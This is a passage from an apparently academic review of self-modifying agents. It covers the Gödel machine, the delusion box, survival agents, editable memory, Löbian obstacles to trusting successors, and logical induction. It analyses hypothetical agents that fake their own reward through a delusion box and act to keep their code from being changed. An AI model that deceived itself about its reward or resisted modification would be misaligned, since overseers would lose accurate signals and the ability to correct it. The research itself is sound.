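The self-modifying program with 50 cells had to learn x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z, moving on as its rewards improved. It mastered the last function after about 100 million trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. Much of that advantage may come from the graded series of tasks, since the figure for random search assumes a direct attempt at the hardest one. The program made about half a million changes to itself, of which about 200 survived. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start and much less near the end, when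 little was left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues find this interesting but say it is hard to tell how far the program had learned to improve its own learning.

They also summarise an experiment in which two self-modifying agents shared a space of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to fetch a second key and open a second door before either could reach the goal. At first, the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials, the average trial was 60 times shorter, across four simulations.

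The standard self-modifying policy did less well in a later test. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) put self-modifying policies in 13-by-13 mazes without telling them where one attempt ended and the next began. After 80 million steps in the harder mazes, the standard version had mostly learned to favour the single direction that led best towards the goal. A neural network with a memory learned almost perfect routes in four of the ten hard mazes but often got stuck in the others. A self-modifying policy that could use such a network, and learned when to ignore it, performed best.

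### Luck and trends

The success-story algorithm does not determine why reward increased. Schmidhuber conceded in 1994 that a change the system counts as useful may be a fluke, and that harmful changes can survive because better ones come later and compensate for them. In the example where the change at step 400 was supposed to improve later learning, the averages would have been the same if that change had had no effect.

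An agent can permanently keep a harmful change if it was unlucky before making it. Suppose its original policy earns 0.07 per step on average, but through bad luck it earns only 20 in the first 400 steps, or 0.05 per step. A change at step 400 that lowers the true average to 0.06 will look like an improvement. More data will not correct the mistake, because the agent's average since the change will approach 0.06, which is still above 0.05.

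A trend in the world can have the same effect. If reward per step at time t is kt, whatever the agent does, the average since step s is k(t + s)/2, which is higher for later changes, so every change survives, however useless. If reward steadily shrinks, the algorithm undoes every change, however good. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense in a world where reward constantly falls. They argue that a learner with one life and no other source of knowledge has nothing better to go on than the record so far, and that the algorithm tests every surviving change again at the next evaluation. I find this convincing for falling reward, where the agent loses some good changes during a bad stretch but might rediscover them. The argument is weaker for the unlucky start, because repeating the test does not help when the standard of comparison is wrong.

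The algorithm also undervalues exploration. The rover collects 5 samples a day on the old path. Suppose a change makes it try the new path once, the path yields nothing, and the rover goes back. Its average since the change is 4.5 after ten days and always stays below 5, so any evaluation will undo the change, even though the trial was a good bet beforehand. If the rover stored the result only in the probabilities that the algorithm restores, it also loses what it learned and may repeat the trial. Undoing the change doesn't recover the missed samples either, because, as Schmidhuber wrote in 1994, the algorithm can reverse changes to the policy but not what the agent has done to the world in the meantime.

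### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described an agent that judges a rewrite of its own software before making it. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which interacts with the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. It can rewrite any part of this software, including the proof searcher.

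The searcher works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its starting program, the rewards and costs of its actions, what it may assume about its environment, and its utility function. In the standard case, the utility u of a situation is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. A rewrite goes ahead only when the machine has proved a statement of the form

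u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(do not switch, and keep searching).

The right-hand side includes everything the unchanged machine might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 1 per step. It has found rewrite A, which would raise the reward to 2 per step, and its axioms imply that another 100 steps of searching will turn up rewrite B, which would raise it to 3. Each switch takes 10 steps without reward.

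| Choice | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep searching, then switch to B | 100 × 1 + 890 × 3 = 2,770 |
| Switch to a version of A that deletes the proof searcher | 990 × 2 = 1,980 |
| Switch to a version of A that keeps the searcher, then to B | 100 × 2 + 880 × 3 = 2,840 |

The machine will reject the version of A that doubles the reward but deletes the searcher, and accept the version that keeps the searcher. Here too, an early change gets credit for later ones, but the machine calculates that credit in advance.

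Under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, switching to any rewrite the machine accepts has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. Not switching means continuing to search, so its utility includes the value of every rewrite the search would later produce. If waiting for one of those were better, the machine could not have proved that switching now is better. The same reasoning covers the rewrites that follow this one, so Schmidhuber sees no need for separate levels of learning, learning to learn, and so on.

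The theorem is easy to prove because it leaves the hard proof to the machine. Before accepting a rewrite that deletes the searcher, the machine must prove that nothing the searcher could still find would be worth more. It doesn't have to calculate the utility of rewriting or of continuing to search, only show which is higher. Some rewrites avoid the difficulty. For example, making part of the searcher run twice as fast will help almost whatever it finds later.

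### Optimal according to what?

The theorem measures utility by the machine's own axioms and utility function, whether or not they are right, so it would count either of two opposite switches in the rover's two-day problem as optimal, ignoring the time spent on proofs. Suppose a machine was going to stay on the old path, and one of its axioms gives the new path a 40% chance of yielding 10 samples a day. It can prove that it should switch to the trial, which has an expected yield of 11 samples against 10 for the old path. If the axiom puts the chance at 20%, the trial's expected yield falls to 8 samples, and a machine that was going to run the trial can prove that it should switch to the old path.

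With suitable axioms, though, the machine can value exploration in a way the success-story algorithm cannot. Schmidhuber notes that an experiment may be worth doing even if its result suggests carrying on as before. The machine's utility function also determines how many resources it will devote to later versions of itself. A machine with an expected lifetime of 100 years might find a proof that it should use ten of those years to build faster hardware.

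For some goals, the machine would prefer a successor that does not learn. If it gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever, it may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. It may also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

### When no proof arrives

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine has to ignore real improvements that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it will never prove any rewrite useful.

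A more extreme objection is that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited life. I think he is right about this, but a limited life also leaves less time to find a proof.

The first searcher Schmidhuber proposes runs proof-writing programs in rounds and gives each one time in proportion to its probability. He proves that it is slower than the best such program by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. A program of 20 instructions from a set of 10 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which makes the factor around 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search could take about 3,000 years even if the program itself needs only one step. Schmidhuber answers that the machine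 can also rewrite the searcher, which might remove most of the delay. But it would have to find its first proof with the slow searcher.

Work from 2013 to 2018 found another obstacle, which arises when the rewritten machine will itself rely on proofs. Some recent coding agents are named after the Gödel machine but judge their changes by tests instead of proofs.

A machine that finds no proof keeps running its initial program, except during the time it spends searching. Schmidhuber suggests that this program could be a learner that uses the success-story algorithm. It would then keep improving by trial, still at risk of being misled by luck, while the proof searcher looked for something better. Both parts would depend on records inside the machine, since the success-story algorithm needs intact copies of the old settings and the proof searcher needs a correct description of its own code.

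## 2011 to 2012: agents whose code and memory can be changed by the world

Schmidhuber's two methods depend on records that stay as the agent left them. In 2011 and 2012 the computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped that assumption. They took a theoretical agent that nothing in the world can damage and gave the world access to its observations, code and memory.

### AIXI, an agent outside the world

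They started from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which has unlimited computing power. Each hypothesis it weighs is a computer program that might be producing its observations. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so one of 10 bits starts with four times the weight of one of 12 bits. AIXI drops every program that contradicts its history. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value:

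V(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a) · [w · u(hao) + max V(hao, a′)].

Here ρ is the probability that the remaining programs give to an observation o, u is the utility of the longer history hao, and w is a weight that depends on how far ahead the step is. The "max" means that AIXI assumes its later self will choose the best action a′ for whatever it has seen by then. This assumption is reasonable because the later self has a complete record and the same code.

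No computer can run AIXI, and even in theory it can settle into suboptimal behaviour, as Orseau points out in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. It explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward, and in some environments it stops too early.

### Four goals and a way to cheat

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that choose in the same way as AIXI but value different things.

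| Agent | What it values |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in each observation, added up over a fixed number of steps |
| Goal-seeking | The first observation that shows success, worth half as much for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can within a fixed number of steps |

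Each agent also has a *delusion box* between the world and its senses. The agent can send the box a program that changes its observations before it receives them. A rover with such a box could stay still and make its counter read 10 samples every day.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box to fake its reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns probability P to the box being real. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because a real box delivers the maximum of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without it. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. For a rover that earns half the maximum without the box, this threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine's design would not prevent this. A proof that the box brings more reward would be correct.

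The goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that would show success if faking them is quicker than succeeding. If real success takes five steps and a fake takes one, real success is worth 1/32 and the fake is worth 1/2. The agent then uses the box once it assigns the box a probability above 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box show something trivial to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, because it would make errors predicting a real landscape.

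Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps looking at the world. Suppose it considers four worlds equally likely, each with a different landscape, and three of them contain a box. If it makes a real box show zeros, it learns only that its world has a box, which leaves three worlds with a total initial probability of three quarters. If it looks at the landscape instead, it can rule out all but one world, which had an initial probability of one quarter.

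In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent can't put new knowledge into its own observations, because it already knows what it would put there. The agent also has no reason to enter a trap where every observation is the same, even though it could then predict everything perfectly.

Ring and Orseau mostly offer informal arguments, not proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent shows only that a version that already knows its environment will not use the box constantly. Everitt and colleagues point to utility functions, some by Bill Hibbard, that can prevent other agents from deceiving themselves.

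### Noise that looks like knowledge

Orseau acknowledges in the interview that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works only in a world without chance. If events are random, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

Suppose a rover can spend the day either watching a screen that turns black or white at random or trying a new path that has a 40% chance of yielding samples. Entropy measures how unpredictable an observation is. It is 1 bit for the screen and about 0.97 bits for the path, so a rover that seeks entropy will watch the screen.

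*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares this agent with a later one that seeks information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about which world it is in. An information-seeking rover expects to gain no information from the screen, because it already knows that the screen is random. It expects to gain the full 0.97 bits from the path, because one trial settles the question. By the next day there is nothing more to learn from the path, but an entropy-seeking rover can still get one bit a day from the screen. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it did not take.

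Neither agent has to balance exploration against reward, because both value only exploration. This also limits their usefulness, since a knowledge-seeking rover might discover that the new path yields 10 samples a day and then leave to explore something else instead of collecting them.

### A world that can rewrite the agent

In a 2011 companion paper, Orseau and Ring let the agent choose its next code and let the environment read that code, so the environment can reward the agent for changing its code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer that gives the agent more reward than it could earn in any other way, provided it turns itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and if the offer turns out to be false, the agent can no longer do anything about it.

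Suppose a rover that accepts the offer becomes a simpleton, and then gets 10 samples a day if the offer is genuine and none if it is not. A rover that refuses gets 5 either way. A reward-seeking rover should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more likely genuine than not, and so would prefer a successor that cannot learn.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment change the code as well. At each step the agent proposes its next code, but the environment decides which code runs. For comparison they add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. Exploration helps this agent somewhat, because it can avoid dangers it knows about. But suppose the environment deletes its code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes safe.

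With a delusion box, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, at least in the simple case that Ring and Orseau analyse. In that case, the only possible change to the agent's code turns it into a simpleton that gets no reward. The box gives the agent the maximum reward at every step as long as its code survives, so it only needs to protect its code. It still gathers real information, because it can fake the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, but that information is useful to it only for avoiding threats.

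When the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box, they have to replace their observations, which blinds them to threats. The goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent needs information to live longer, but each surprise counts against it as an error.

The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to keep its code intact, because if it became a simpleton it would no longer choose informative actions. The danger makes it more cautious, but it still has to find out something new as well as survive.

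### Records that may be false

In their 2012 work on memory, Orseau and Ring assume that the environment can edit the agent's record of the past but can't change its code. The agent must later act on that record, even though the events in it may never have happened.

An agent that always makes the same choice after the same history can check the record against its own policy. If its policy is to abandon the new path after one failure, and the record shows a second attempt after a failure, something has altered the record. But a record that passes this check may still be false. An environment could let the record grow by 100 steps, delete the last 50, change the last remaining observation, and continue from there. Every action in the record would still match the agent's policy, and the environment could repeat this any number of times.

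A trustworthy clock would expose this trick, because the record would be too short. Even with a clock, some environments could deceive the prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents without limit. The agents there settle into behaviour that a program can predict, so the environment can write a false history with the right length and actions.

Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent with a clock only a finite number of times. If the agent's actions were predictable, two worlds could differ only in the results of actions it never takes, and it would never tell them apart. But Orseau had already proved that the agent eventually learns about its world. He and Ring point out a gap in the argument, which is that an environment might be able to turn a true history into a false one by systematically changing its symbols, without predicting anything.

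This check would be harder for a successor with a different design, because it would need to know its predecessor's policy. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent could check its history if its code might have changed too.

Editable memory can also make random behaviour necessary. Imagine a rover that takes one of two paths each day, and whose memory is reset to blank after every day without a reward. The environment records which path the rover takes the first time its memory is blank. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 only on days when the rover takes the other path. A deterministic rover starts every day with the same blank memory, so it always takes the same path and never gets a reward. A rover that tosses a coin gets a reward on about half the days. With a reliable memory, a deterministic rover could switch paths once and keep taking the rewarded one.

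However, random choice makes false records harder to detect. An agent that chooses at random cannot work out exactly which actions it would have taken, so it loses its simplest test of the record. Orseau and Ring leave this problem open as well.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to work out which worlds could have left it with the record it has. For an observer that takes no actions, Orseau and Ring multiply each world's prior probability by a weight, the share of discounted time during which that world would produce the record. With a discount factor of 0.9, a world that always produces the record has a weight of 1, while a world that produces it only once, ten steps after the start, has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035. If the two worlds were equally likely at first, the one that always produces the record is now almost 29 times as likely as the other.

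The calculation is harder for an agent that acts, because its record depends on its earlier actions, which depended on the records it had then. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken. They doubt that there is a single correct way to assign these probabilities.

### Only the first program is left to choose

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the whole agent inside the world. They first let the world store and change both the agent's code and its memory. No agent can then do best in every world, because for any agent there is a possible world that gives it no reward and gives every other agent the maximum.

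Until this point a separate, infinitely fast machine had run the agent's code. Orseau and Ring now remove that machine and let the environment do the computing, as a real computer does inside the physical world. The agent becomes a part of the world that changes from one step to the next. Its designers choose the initial program π₁, of at most L bits, that has the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

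Here πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ is the probability of that state given the earlier ones, and γₜ is the weight on utility at that step. AIXI's equation has a "max" at each future step. This one has none, because π₁ is the only choice and the world computes everything that follows from it, including what the agent learns, how it changes itself and what it builds. The limit L is the number of bits the agent's programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. The program can grow past L once it is running.

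For the rover with two days to drive, the programmers might compare a program that always takes the old path with one that tries the new path and leaves a note. As before, trying the new path is worthwhile only if the note is more likely than not to survive the night. Neither program has to contain a goal or calculate the value of information, because the programmers have already chosen the goal and done the calculation.

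Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The initial program is a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and its utility is 1 for each step on which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. With enough cells, the best starting square might learn about its surroundings and avoid the gliders.

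The equation defines the best agent but doesn't show how to find it, and Orseau and Ring admit that they know far too little about ρ for the real world. Orseau told the interviewer that some people find the framework too general or too difficult to use, and that they should blame the real world for this. Fallenstein and Soares later used a similar model for their proof-based agents.

### When memory is too small

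Even an agent whose memory the world can't change may not have room to store everything, and with fixed computing power it can't keep rereading a history that never stops growing. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, judge agents by their average reward over an endless future, subject to a limit on computation.

An agent can fall short in this setting by forgetting, or losing information that would still be useful, or by *implasticity*, failing to take in new information that would be useful. Kumar and colleagues describe both in terms of information. Suppose a rover has room for only one of two unrelated facts. The old one provides 2 bits of useful information about the future, and the new one provides 3. If the rover keeps the old fact, it forgoes 3 bits through implasticity. If it replaces the old fact with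 the new one, it loses 2 bits through forgetting. The rover would lose no useful information by discarding a fact about a path that no longer exists.

In one example, an agent chooses between two coins of unknown bias, and at each step a new coin may replace an old one. If the chance of replacement is 10%, a result from ten steps ago has only a 35% chance of coming from the current coin.

Another of their examples is simple enough to work through. An agent tries to predict noisy readings of a drifting quantity, such as a temperature. At each step the quantity shrinks to 0.9 of its value and receives a random push with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each reading, O, has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's entire memory is one number, μ. It predicts that the next reading will be 0.9μ, observes O, and then updates its memory:

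new μ = 0.9μ + α(O − 0.9μ).

If μ is 2, the agent predicts 1.8. If the reading is then 3.8 and the step size α is 0.35, the new μ is 1.8 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.5. The table gives the predictions' long-run average squared error, which follows from these equations.

| Step size α | What the update does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes in nothing | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | Takes in little of each reading | 1.75 |
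| 0.35 | Best balance | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | Discards most of the old estimate | 1.79 |
| 1 | Keeps only the latest reading | 2.06 |

An agent that knew the current temperature exactly would still have an average squared error of 1.25, because it could not foresee the next push or the next measurement error. With the best step size, a reading has only about 7% of its original weight after five more steps. An agent with the full history still could not do better in the long run, because the single running estimate already contains all the past information that helps predict the next reading.

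Forgetting can also be harmless if relearning is quick. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but can relearn it for a year-long project. They are more critical of a common industry practice in which a company trains a new model from scratch each month on the previous year's data. The new model reuses data but none of the computation that went into earlier models. It also cannot acquire skills that take more than a year of data to learn.

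An agent can leave some of its memory in the world. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see spatial paths needed less memory to learn a good policy. A rover that sees its predecessor's wheel tracks can tell without a note that the path has been tried, although the wind may erase the tracks.

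### What to write down

If writing a note takes time or space, the predecessor has to decide which notes are worth writing. A note's value depends on what the successor would do without it. Suppose the first rover has tried the new path and knows whether it yields 10 samples a day or none. Its replacement will not know about the trial unless it finds a note. The table shows how many extra samples the replacement would collect because of each note.

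| Note | One day left | Two days left |
|---|---|---|
| "New path yields 10" | 5 | 0 |
| "New path yields none" | 0 | 5 |

With one day left, a replacement without a note takes the old path and collects 5 samples. A note reporting that the new path is good raises this to 10, while a note reporting that it is bad changes nothing. With two days left, a replacement without a note tries the new path itself, since it can use the result on the second day. If the new path is good, it collects 20 samples with or without the note. If the new path is bad, the note prevents a wasted day and raises its total from 5 samples to 10.

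If each note takes as long to write as one sample takes to collect, the first rover should report only successes when one day is left and only failures when two days are left. If each copy of a note has an independent 80% chance of surviving, the rover should write a useful note only once, because the first copy is worth 4 samples and a second adds only 0.8, less than the one sample the rover could collect in the same time.

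## 2013 to 2018: trusting a successor that will know more

With two paths and two days, a rover can work out what its replacement would do with each possible note. But a replacement is most useful when it will see things its maker has not seen, or do calculations its maker has no time for. The maker then can't know what the replacement will do when deciding whether to build it.

Planning all of a successor's reactions in advance soon becomes hopeless. A rover with 20 yes-or-no sensors can receive about a million different readings. If it can respond to each with one of two actions, the number of possible policies has more than 315,000 digits. *Embedded Agency* points out that it is strange to expect the smaller, earlier agent to search through all the reactions of a larger, later one.

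Engineers already rely on machines whose actions they cannot predict. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to expect strong moves. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably in this way about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what minds much smarter than their own would do.

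The problem does not appear in classical decision theory, which assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Good's agent doesn't know whether it will rain, but it knows what it would do in either case. If such an agent knows that its successor will be rational, it can already work out the successor's whole policy.

### Agents that act on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. A property *tiles* if agents that have it will keep it when they modify themselves or build successors. The agents in the paper act only on proofs, and they want successors that do the same.

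Suppose a rover is deciding whether to build a successor, which would reach a bridge tomorrow. Both use the same proof system, T, a set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and relevant facts about rovers and bridges. The successor will cross if and only if T proves S, "crossing is safe". The first rover will build the successor only if T proves that the successor will not make an unsafe crossing.

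This is difficult even though both rovers accept the same proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. In symbols, if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P, where ⊢ means "proves" and □P is the statement that T proves P.

Anyone who relies on T would happily accept "if T proves P, then P is true" for every P. But T can prove this only for statements that it proves anyway. The reason is as follows:

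1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Add the assumption that P is false, and call the larger system T*.
2. T* proves that T does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T cannot create a contradiction. T* is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so T* must be inconsistent. That means T contradicts "P is false", and therefore T proves P.

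### Why the rover cannot approve its equal

The first rover's attempt to approve the second goes like this:

1. It knows the second rover's design, so it can prove that the second rover will cross exactly when T proves S.
2. It needs to prove that if the second rover crosses, S is true.
3. Given the design, this amounts to proving "if T proves S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves S.

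The first rover can therefore approve the second only if T already proves that the crossing is safe. If safety depends on tomorrow's sensor reading, the first rover needs such a proof for every possible reading, which defeats the purpose of having a successor that can learn.

The first rover cannot even rule out an obvious mistake by the second. Suppose a reading shows that the bridge has collapsed. The first rover can prove that crossing would then be unsafe, but not that the second rover would stay put. If T contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, including "crossing is safe", and the second rover would drive into the ravine. To rule this out, the first rover would have to prove in T that T is consistent.

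If the second rover considers only proofs up to a certain length, the first could check all of them beforehand, but then it would be doing its successor's thinking. It also can't add the missing principle to T as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, a system that includes "if this system proves P, then P is true" for every P also proves every P, including the false ones. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when it considers a rewrite that will keep relying on its current axioms.

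Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its own choices. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of what it would get from each choice, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Suppose it found a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It would take the $5, and both claims would be true, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove that the claims are true if they are provable. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the claims themselves, so with enough time to search, it takes the $5.

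### A weaker system for each generation

The simple remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. T₀ is the weakest system that is good enough for a rover's work. T₁ is T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. None of these systems includes the principle about itself, so Löb's theorem is not a problem.

| Rover | Its proof system | Strongest successor it can approve |
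|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None that is good enough |

Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred successors instead of three, but the line still ends. Each rover can also prove less than the one before, even though it was built to know more, so it may have to refuse an action that its predecessor would have approved on the same evidence.

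### A standard with no fixed number

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) proposes a way for every generation to use the same system. It relies on assertibility, roughly the standing a statement has once someone has a good proof of it. A statement is assertible to degree 2 if it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for higher degrees. In simplified form, the first rover acts only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ, while the second needs a proof for degree κ − 1.

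1. If the second rover takes an action, it is assertible that the action makes the goal assertible to degree κ − 1.
2. It is also assertible that the second rover took the action.
3. Together these make it assertible that the goal is assertible to degree κ − 1. In other words, the goal is assertible to degree κ.
4. This meets the first rover's standard, so it may build the second.

The argument never infers "true" from "assertible", which is the step Löb's theorem blocks. If κ were 3, however, the line of successors would end after three, as it did with T₃. Weaver avoids this by giving κ no definite value. One can think of κ as an unspecified, very large number, so that κ and κ − 1 are in effect the same standard.

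In return, the first rover gives up proving that its successor will achieve the goal. It proves only that the goal is assertible to a degree nobody can state. Weaver admits the system is nonstandard, but thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard solution.

Loosening the standard of proof carries another risk, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose a rover has to send one signal to Earth, on any day. It trusts tomorrow's rover to make sure the signal goes out, so it waits. Every later rover reasons the same way, and the signal never goes out. No rover meets a contradiction, because there are always days left. A known last day would prevent this, since the rover on that day could not wait.

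*Embedded Agency* says that a successful theory must avoid both this paradox and the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The models that came closest by 2018 covered only limited agents such as satisficers, which accept any option above some threshold. An agent that wants the best successor has more to prove, because it must compare each candidate with the alternatives.

Some cautious methods of choosing actions don't tend to tile. A *quantilizer* picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted set of actions, because an error may have inflated the highest score. But one of those actions might be to build a successor that always takes the highest-scoring option, and the quantilizer has no particular reason to avoid it.

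Proofs may still be useful for narrower purposes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues that self-modifying programs should have to attach a proof to each change, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. If people keep the proof checker outside the program's reach, they can trust it on grounds that the program could not prove.

### Growing and building a successor

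A rover that never builds anything has the same problem with proofs. If it starts with T₁₀₀ and has to approve the next day's reasoning every evening, it runs out of usable systems after a hundred days. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a driver who plans a route to a new city but trusts a later self to handle the details of the journey.

Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy is part of her own world, so growing is the same problem for her as building a successor. In both cases she wants a later agent that knows more than she does now and still serves her present goal.

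Human bodies make it much easier for people to change themselves than to copy themselves and change the copy, but a program can often copy itself more easily than it can safely edit the code it is running.

The two cases still differ in practice, because an agent that stays as it is can keep a goal it could not write down, while an agent that builds a separate successor has to get the goal into it. Demski and Garrabrant accept that building a successor therefore raises the problem of specifying values more directly. They add that the successor may also find the goal hard to interpret, and compare it to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its aims. The adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

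### From proofs to probabilities

An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by accepting high probability instead of requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Suppose crossing the bridge safely brings 10 samples and staying on this side brings 5. The first rover thinks there is an even chance that its successor will find a proof that crossing is safe. If T is sound, a successor with permission to cross will collect 7.5 samples on average. Suppose the first rover also thinks there is a 1% chance that T is unsound, in which case it expects the successor to crash and collect nothing. With permission to cross, the successor will then collect 0.99 × 7.5 ≈ 7.4 samples on average, compared with 5 under a ban. The first rover should give permission as long as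 it thinks the chance that T is unsound is below one third.

To reason like this, an agent needs probabilities for statements that it could in principle settle by calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for producing them. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where efficient programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and it sets the prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits at limited risk. An agent that uses the method also comes to trust its later beliefs. In the long run, its probability for a statement, given that its later self will assign that statement a probability above 90%, is at least about 90%. This resembles Total Trust, but it concerns the probabilities of statements and holds only in the long run.

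Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition depends on which modifications are available, so a rover that could only repaint its successor would easily count as trusting it.

Their main theorem is about an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best given its earlier beliefs. The agent chooses one action at a time, and can act now to force a particular later choice, b.

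1. Assume that forcing b is worth exactly as much as taking an action that looks the same from outside and choosing b later anyway.
2. Forcing b is then worth no more than the best later choice the agent could name today.
3. Assume that the agent expects whatever it later chooses by its own rule to be at least that good.
4. The agent then has no reason to force b, and can leave its later self free to choose.

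The agent does not have to predict which action its later self will take, but the argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 3. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. In Good's theorem, the matching step followed from how the agent would update its beliefs. An agent with limited computing power cannot rely on that, so here the step has to be assumed.

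A further assumption rules out failures of coordination. Suppose an agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets its first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it should press red now. It would then gain from a modification that made it press green both times.

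The theorem also covers only modifications that are certain to work and change a single choice, whereas a new successor would usually change many. Some such limit may be unavoidable for agents that learn, because they never finish observing the effects of a permanent change. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski reports a follow-up paper in which any action may disrupt the agent's later reasoning with some probability. According to its abstract, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption in step 3, allowing a shortfall that disappears on average as the agent learns.

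Logical induction does not yet solve this problem. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent has not had time to think, and an updateless agent would keep acting on them. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might fix this, but have not proved that these are enough.

In the discussion of his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seemed strong enough and needed solutions that were less suspicious. He has also given less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. He now studies agents that do update, and asks when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust one representing the progress of AI. The self-trust result does not answer this, because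 it concerns only an inductor's view of its own later beliefs.

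## 2012 to 2020: when self-modification is harmless, and when errors grow

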